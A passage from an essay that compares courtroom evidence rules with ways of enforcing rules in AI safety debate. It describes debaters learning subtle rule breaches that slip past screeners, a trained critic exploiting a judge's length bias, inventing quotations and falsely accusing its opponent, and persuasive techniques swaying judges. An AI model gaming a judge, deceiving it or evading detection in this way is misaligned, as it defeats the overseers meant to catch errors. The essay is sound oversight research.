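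Dufraimont concludes that neither the jury nor the contest between lawyers explains all of evidence law. She finds juries generally competent. In a study of thousands of US criminal trials in the 1950s, judges agreed with the jury's verdict about 75% of the time. But juries have trouble with statistics and expert testimony, and they trust doubtful confessions too much. In her view, a rule is justified if it corrects a real weakness in how juries reason, whether or not judges would do better. The same test suits AI debate, where a rule must correct a weakness that the particular debate judge has.

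Wittlin has another reason for holding judges and jurors to the same rules. Trusting judges with evidence that jurors may not see implies that jurors are inferior, which she considers harmful in a democracy. AI debate doesn't raise this concern, so its designers can give a weak judge stricter rules than a strong one.

### Complaints about adversarial trials

Some critics think a contest between advocates is a poor way to find the truth, whatever its rules. Michael and colleagues collected their main complaints. The outcome depends partly on which side has the more skilful lawyer. In US criminal cases, the prosecution usually has more money, better access to the crime scene, and help from the police and forensic laboratories. Lawyers can hold back evidence to surprise the other side. Trials are so long and expensive that lawyers may settle for plea bargains against their clients' interests.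 Each side also distorts the facts, for example in how it handles witnesses.

Michael and colleagues think that AI debate avoids some of these problems. If both debaters are copies of one model, neither has more skill or better access to information. Long debates are also much more practical for machines than for people in a courtroom. Critics often prefer an inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate gathers the evidence. Michael and colleagues reply that an AI could do that job only if its training rewarded it for seeking the truth. Nobody knows how to ensure that, and debate is an attempt to do so.

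Their reply also limits what AI debate can borrow from continental Europe. A court can safely admit most evidence if it trusts the official who directs the inquiry, but a debate judge who knows less than the debaters is poorly placed to play that role.

Identical debaters don't guarantee an even contest, though, because one answer may be easier to defend. A long debate also takes up a human judge's time, even if the debaters are cheap to run.

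Debaters with the same information can still surprise each other by saving a strong point for the last turn. In the hidden-story debates, the judge could always ask for another round, so debaters had to expect a reply. Even so, in about two of the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate, before anyone could respond.

Another weakness Dufraimont mentions is that nobody presents evidence that helps neither side. Suppose one debater must argue that a drug increases the risk of heart attacks and the other that it reduces the risk, when it does neither. Neither debater has much reason to show the judge a trial that found no difference. The 2018 design handles this better because debaters choose their own answers, so one could choose "no effect".

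Michael and colleagues have no general reply to the complaint about distorted facts. They consider it an open question whether weighing two opposing accounts leads to the truth.

### Professional discipline and training

A lawyer who lies to a court risks a fine, suspension or loss of their licence, and may have to appear before the same judge again. Prosecutors also have an ethical duty to seek justice, not just a conviction. These pressures don't stop all misconduct, but they give lawyers a reason to respect the purpose of a rule even when they could get around its wording.

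AI debaters have no career to protect. During training, a penalty makes improper arguments less common only if they are detected. Suppose an improper argument raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and a debater caught using one loses. If a screener catches 90% of crude versions and 10% of subtle ones, a crude version wins 7% of the time and a subtle one 63%. Honest arguments win 50% of the time, so training will remove the crude version and encourage the subtle one. The screener will then catch fewer violations even if debaters are committing more of them.

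Lawyers look for loopholes too, but training can test the same rule in many thousands of debates, and a model can learn to exploit a loophole even if nobody has noticed it. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length without being told about it.

### Measuring whether a rule works

AI debate also has an advantage over courts because designers can test a rule on questions with known answers instead of inferring its value from its age or stated purpose. If a rule raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, designers would need about 900 debates with the rule and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates between February and August 2023, but models can produce 1,800 far more quickly, at least when another model is the judge.

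Even "known" answers can be doubtful. Debaters in the hidden-story experiment thought that about 10% of the answers marked as correct were arguable and another 3% were probably wrong. Michael and colleagues therefore estimated that a judge could achieve at most about 92.5% accuracy. An experiment with a flawed answer key may not show a rule's benefit if judges are already close to such a limit.

The debaters also need to be good at defending wrong answers. When GPT-4 was the only adviser, human judges chose correctly 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may partly explain why it defended false answers so badly. A rule against misleading arguments might seem unnecessary if it were tested only with such debaters. Designers should therefore test each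 rule with debaters trained to win from either side, and again after the debaters have trained under the rule.

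## Enforcing the rules in an AI debate

A rule of evidence affects a decision only if someone notices breaches and acts on them. Courts rely mostly on the opposing lawyer to notice breaches and on the trial judge to rule on them. Designers of AI debates could copy that arrangement, but they could also use a screener, a penalty in training or an instruction to the debate judge.

### How courts enforce the rules

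Lawyers can try to stop forbidden evidence before the trial starts. In the cycling case, the company's lawyer can ask for an early ruling on the collision file. Under Rule 103, in the federal rules published by U.S. Courts, a side that loses a definitive ruling doesn't have to raise the point again to preserve it for appeal. But if the judge excludes the file and the cyclist's lawyer mentions it anyway, the company's lawyer must object at that moment, according to the drafters' notes in Justia's *Rule 103*.

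An objection must be prompt and must state a specific ground unless the context makes it obvious. If the trial judge excludes evidence, the side that offered it must explain what it would have shown, unless that is obvious. An appeal court can use this explanation, called an offer of proof, to see what the jury missed.

Jurors shouldn't hear disputes over whether evidence is admissible. Under Rule 103, courts should avoid suggesting inadmissible evidence to jurors "by any means", because the drafters thought excluding evidence was likely to be "a pointless procedure" if the jury learned of it anyway. The trial judge can hold a quiet conference at the bench or a hearing without the jury, as vLex's *Hearings Out of the Jury's Presence* explains. Under Rule 104, the jury must be absent for some disputes, such as whether a confession is admissible. When deciding what to admit, the trial judge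 may consider hearsay and most other material that the rules would keep from jurors.

Sometimes a trial judge admits evidence on the promise of further proof. The mechanic's letter warning about the brakes doesn't show what the depot manager knew unless he received it, so the judge might admit the letter on condition that the cyclist's lawyer later proves he did. If that proof never comes, the company's lawyer has to ask the judge to strike the letter, because the judge has no duty to keep track. The commentary in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 104* says that the judge should then instruct the jury about the stricken evidence, and that extreme prejudice could lead to a mistrial.

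A wrong ruling is grounds for appeal only if it affected a party's substantial rights. Lawyers call lesser mistakes harmless errors. An advocate who did not object at trial usually cannot raise the issue on appeal, because a timely objection would have let the trial judge and the other side fix the problem. Appeal courts can make an exception for plain errors that affected substantial rights. The drafters expected this exception to apply more often to evidence wrongly admitted than to evidence wrongly excluded, because without an offer of proof the record may not show the mistake. A screener in an AI debate should therefore store everything it removes where the debate judge cannot see it, because otherwise nobody will be able to find the screener's errors.

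### Four routes

*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* suggested training debaters to follow the rules or having a mediator screen their arguments. Courtroom practice adds objections by the opponent and instructions to the fact-finder.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Whom designers must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | Each turn, before anyone else reads it | The turn, an edited turn or a request to rewrite it | The screener | It removes honest arguments or misses reworded breaches |
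| Objections | A turn and a complaint that names the rule | A ruling to keep or strike the passage | The opponent, to notice breaches, and whoever rules on them | Debaters attack damaging truths and overlook real breaches |
| Training penalty | Practice debates | Debaters with different habits | The detector during training and the debaters afterwards | Debaters reword forbidden content |
| Instruction | The whole transcript and a list of rules | A decision | The debate judge | The judge can't obey, or the warning draws attention to the breach |

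Objections can be more effective in a written debate than in court. Jurors hear a question before anyone can object to it, but software can withhold each turn from the debate judge until the opponent has had a chance to object. Someone other than the debate judge must rule on the objection, because real judges were still influenced by evidence after ruling it inadmissible.

### An invented debate about speed cameras

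In this invented example, a city installed speed cameras at 20 junctions. The debate record consists of one city report, which says injuries at those junctions fell from 50 in the year before to 40 in the year after. Alice argues that the cameras caused the fall, and Bob argues that they did not. Bob is right, because the city had closed its main bridge and traffic through the junctions had dropped by a fifth, but the report doesn't mention the bridge.

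Alice and Bob are copies of one model. Four of their statements break the rules.

| Fault | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim outside the record | Bob | "The city closed the main bridge, so traffic here fell by a fifth." |
| Personal assurance | Alice | "I have checked every figure, and I am certain the cameras worked." |
| Attack on a past error | Alice | "Bob misread a table in our last debate." |
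| Question that assumes an unproved fact | Alice | "If the cameras did nothing, why did drivers slow down?" |

The report has no data on drivers' speeds. The next table shows what each route would probably do.

| Statement | Screener | Objections | Training penalty | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge closure | Deletes it or asks for a source | Alice objects, although it is true | Bob learns to omit such facts or to find sources | The judge is supposed to ignore it but may believe it |
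| Assurance | Deletes it | Bob objects and wins | Alice learns to express certainty in other ways | The judge may discount it |
| Past error | Deletes it | Bob objects and wins | Alice learns to hint at it | The judge may still trust Bob less |
| Drivers slowing down | Sends it back for rewording | It stays if Bob misses the assumption | Alice learns to imply it elsewhere | The judge has to spot the assumption |

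The statement about the bridge closure is the only one of the four that would help the debate judge reach the right answer. It is easy to catch because nothing in the record supports it. If a screener only deleted it, Bob would lose his best argument and Alice would probably win. A better screener would delete it and ask Bob for an offer of proof. If Bob can produce the city's traffic counts, they enter the record and Alice gets an extra turn to answer them.

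The other deletions remove nothing useful to the judge. But the screener has to act before Bob reads Alice's turn, or Bob will defend his reading of the old table and reveal the attack. The screener should also send the question back to Alice instead of deleting it. She could then ask whether the report shows that drivers slowed down, and Bob could truthfully answer that it doesn't.

After training with a penalty, Alice might write, "No careful reader could doubt that the cameras worked," and, "Check Bob's figures with particular care." She might also replace her question with the statement that slower traffic explains the fall in injuries. A detector only for improper questions would miss that statement, but one that checked every factual claim against the record would catch it.

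A general instruction to watch for hidden assumptions leaves the judge to find the one about speed. A specific instruction to ignore any suggestion that drivers slowed down would identify the breach, but it might also make the suggestion more memorable.

### What withholding material costs

Every deletion leaves the judge with less information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how a model's checks of other models' writing change when it can't see the material the writing should be consistent with. In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model answered that the retrieved passages didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

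On a benchmark of claims and source documents, three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the sources and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. These scores average the share of flawed items a judge flagged and the share of sound items it did not flag, so guessing would give 50%. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a judge did not make up for the missing sources.

However, judges given only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% as many errors as they did with the whole source. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered their performance by two to five percentage points. A screener that removes irrelevant text should therefore do little harm, provided it identifies relevant text correctly. In the camera debate, a search for passages about speed cameras would probably miss a relevant notice about a bridge.

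Replacing a source with something milder may be riskier than *Old Chief* suggests, so designers shouldn't assume that a substitute keeps the value of the original. When a judge checked summaries of news articles, having a second, correct summary helped no more than having no source. Adding that summary to the article removed 82% of the gain in precision from the article, meaning that more of the judge's complaints were false alarms. However, a second summary is not quite the same as a plainer version of a piece of evidence, and a reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

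Kumar and colleagues also had models revise their work in response to a judge's complaints. On an instruction-following test, the models met 84% of the requirements before revising, 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, 87% after simply being told to revise, and 90% after receiving an accurate list of their failures. A screener that sends debate turns back for rewriting also prompts revisions with its complaints, so it needs to see the whole record, even if the debate judge doesn't. It should also have to cite the passage behind each complaint. Requiring judges to cite numbered source sentences reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

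None of these experiments involved a debate, where an opponent might supply what the judge lacks. Kumar and colleagues also met only 32 of the 81 numerical targets they set in advance and tested. Designers should therefore measure the downside in their own debates instead of relying on these figures.

### Objections as a tactic

Debaters trained to win will object whenever doing so improves their chances, whether or not they think a rule has been broken. A penalty for failed objections can discourage this. Suppose a successful objection raises Alice's chance of winning by *g* percentage points, and a failed one brings a penalty equivalent to losing *c* points. If her objection succeeds with probability *p*, objecting helps her on average when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*g* + *c*).

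With a fine of 10 points, Alice would need an 83% chance of success to object to a trivial remark worth two points. Striking Bob's claim about the bridge might be worth 40 points, so she would object to it at any chance of success above 20%. A flat fine discourages petty objections much more than attempts to strike the other side's best argument. If the fine equals the gain from striking the passage, she would need a 50% chance for every passage. Designers could estimate the gain by running copies of the judge with and without the passage.

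Objections also depend on the opponent noticing the breach. Because Bob is a copy of Alice, he may have the same blind spots and miss the assumption in her question. In court he would then lose the right to object, but designers don't have to copy that rule. They can restart a debate from any turn, so a program can keep looking for breaches that neither side has raised. The debate judge shouldn't see the objections, since some of the weaker models tested by Elasky and colleagues treated a critic's disagreement as testimony instead of a claim to check.

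Debaters sometimes break a rule too late for their opponent to answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, responds to a training experiment in which critics saved their most valuable attack for the last turn. The post recommends borrowing from American policy debate, a competitive school and college format. In policy debate, speakers can't introduce new arguments in their closing rebuttals, judges know to ignore any new ones, and the side with the burden of proof speaks first and last.

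A commenter on the post proposed a similar rule for AI. Each side would have to set out its whole case at the start, and could add an argument later only in response to something new. Developers would train or prompt the judge to enforce this. Another suggestion in the comments would let a debater give up some reward for an extra round, which Bob could use to answer a false claim in Alice's last turn.

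Commenters with experience of competitive debating were sceptical about copying its formats. One said that the most competitive formats had lost nearly all their rules except two named sides, time limits and a topic, which debaters often avoid, and that judges rewarded fast speech and misused buzzwords. Another objection was that extra roles and rules make it harder to analyse a game in which a model plays against copies of itself. Requiring the whole case at the start also limits the problems debate can solve in theory to a class called MA, in which a checker that can use random numbers verifies a single written proof. This removes the step-by-step search that lets debate reach the class PSPACE. The post and comments report no test of the proposed rules.

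### What developers have tried

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested an AI debate with objections and separate rulings. *Debate as Reward* (2026) may have the closest thing to a working screener. In it, a panel of models decides whether a generated research idea earns a reward. A Moderator opens each round and restricts the discussion to methods. An Analyst breaks the idea into parts, a Critic challenges the analysis and an Evaluator makes the decision.

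Adding a second Analyst and Critic raised the panel's precision to 92.4% but cut its recall to 20.0%, so it missed four in five of the ideas it should have accepted. The researchers suggest that too much criticism caused this. Any system that adds more checkers could have the same problem, but the result doesn't show how well the Moderator enforces its limit. Debaters also have more reason than the panel to evade a moderator, because they defend opposing answers instead of discussing one idea together.

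Kenton and colleagues enforced a word limit with a training penalty, which worked but addressed only one way of exploiting the judge. With 150 words available, the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language. The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its response. Against that judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. A program could have caught the invented quotations by comparing them with the solver's text, but the penalty covered only length.

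The same experiments show the limits of instructions. Every judge's prompt included the words "Ignore persuasive language" and an instruction to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. The second instruction resembles the courtroom ban on claims outside the record. Yet in the run without a critic, the judge came to accept unjustified claims, confident assertions and remarks written in its own voice. Kenton and colleagues did not test a judge without these instructions, so the instructions may still have helped somewhat.

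Developers also put rules in the debaters' prompts. A prompt in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included the warning "Deductions for unverified passages and repeating arguments". The debaters weren't learning from rewards in that study, so the threat could work only as an instruction. When debaters are trained, the training may override the prompt, as Kenton and colleagues found with their nitpicking critic.

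### A test with retrained debaters

Nobody has compared these routes on the same questions, but a recent experiment on human judges shows how designers could. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most, one side used a persuasive technique: anchoring the judge on early information, committing logical fallacies, using jargon or writing at length. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right.

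Each of 369 people judged one debate. The techniques shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The debaters were told to use only facts from the story, so confining debaters to a record may not be enough to prevent this kind of influence.

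The result probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the technique and moved none away. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so they differed in more than style.

A test of enforcement could use the same kind of question, with a known answer and a fixed record, under four conditions.

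| Condition | What the debate judge reads | What debaters' reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Every turn | The judge's decision |
| Instruction | Every turn and a list of forbidden moves | The judge's decision |
| Screening | Only what the screener passes | The judge's decision |
| Training penalty | Every turn | The judge's decision, minus a penalty for each detected breach |

For the condition without a rule, designers could borrow the prompt from Carro and colleagues, which tells debaters to use "persuasive rhetoric" and that winning is their primary objective. A fifth condition could let debaters object to their opponent's breaches. If the screening model also rules on these objections, any difference between the screening and objection conditions should come from relying on the opponent to notice breaches.

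Designers would start with debaters already trained to win without a rule and test them under every condition. They would then train a separate copy under each condition, including no rule, for the same length of time and test all the copies on new questions. They would use the known answers only to measure results, not to reward the debaters. Suppose screening raises accuracy from 65% to 75% at first, but after further training accuracy is 63% without a rule and 66% with screening. The benefit of screening would have fallen from 10 percentage points to 3 as the debaters adapted. Designers can't judge the penalty from the first round of tests, because it has no effect until the debaters have trained with it.

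The test should measure calibration as well as accuracy. Designers can group decisions by the judge's stated confidence and compare that confidence with how often the judge was right. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in 60 debates but right in only 75% of them, and 60% confident in another 40 and right in 60% of those. The gaps are 15 points and zero, which average nine points across the 100 debates. A rule that reduced the average gap without changing accuracy would still be useful when rewards depend on the judge's confidence.

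Counting deletions would miss the honest arguments that debaters stop making. A training penalty deletes nothing, but Bob may stop mentioning the bridge because similar claims have lowered his reward. Before the test, people who know the answer and have access to the sources should list the strongest true arguments for each side. Designers can then count how many of these reach the judge under each condition. They should also have people check a sample of the debates for breaches, because the debaters may have learned to evade the detector used in training.

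The earlier estimate of 900 debates per condition was for testing a single rule. Comparing each of three rules with no rule increases the chance of a false positive, and correcting for that raises the number to about 1,200 per condition. The results would still describe only one set of trained debaters, so designers would need to repeat the training several times. Using human judges for all four conditions would take 4,800 judgments. At the rate Liu and colleagues paid, $4.50 per person plus 50 cents for a correct answer, those judgments would cost between $21,600 and $24,000 before recruitment fees.
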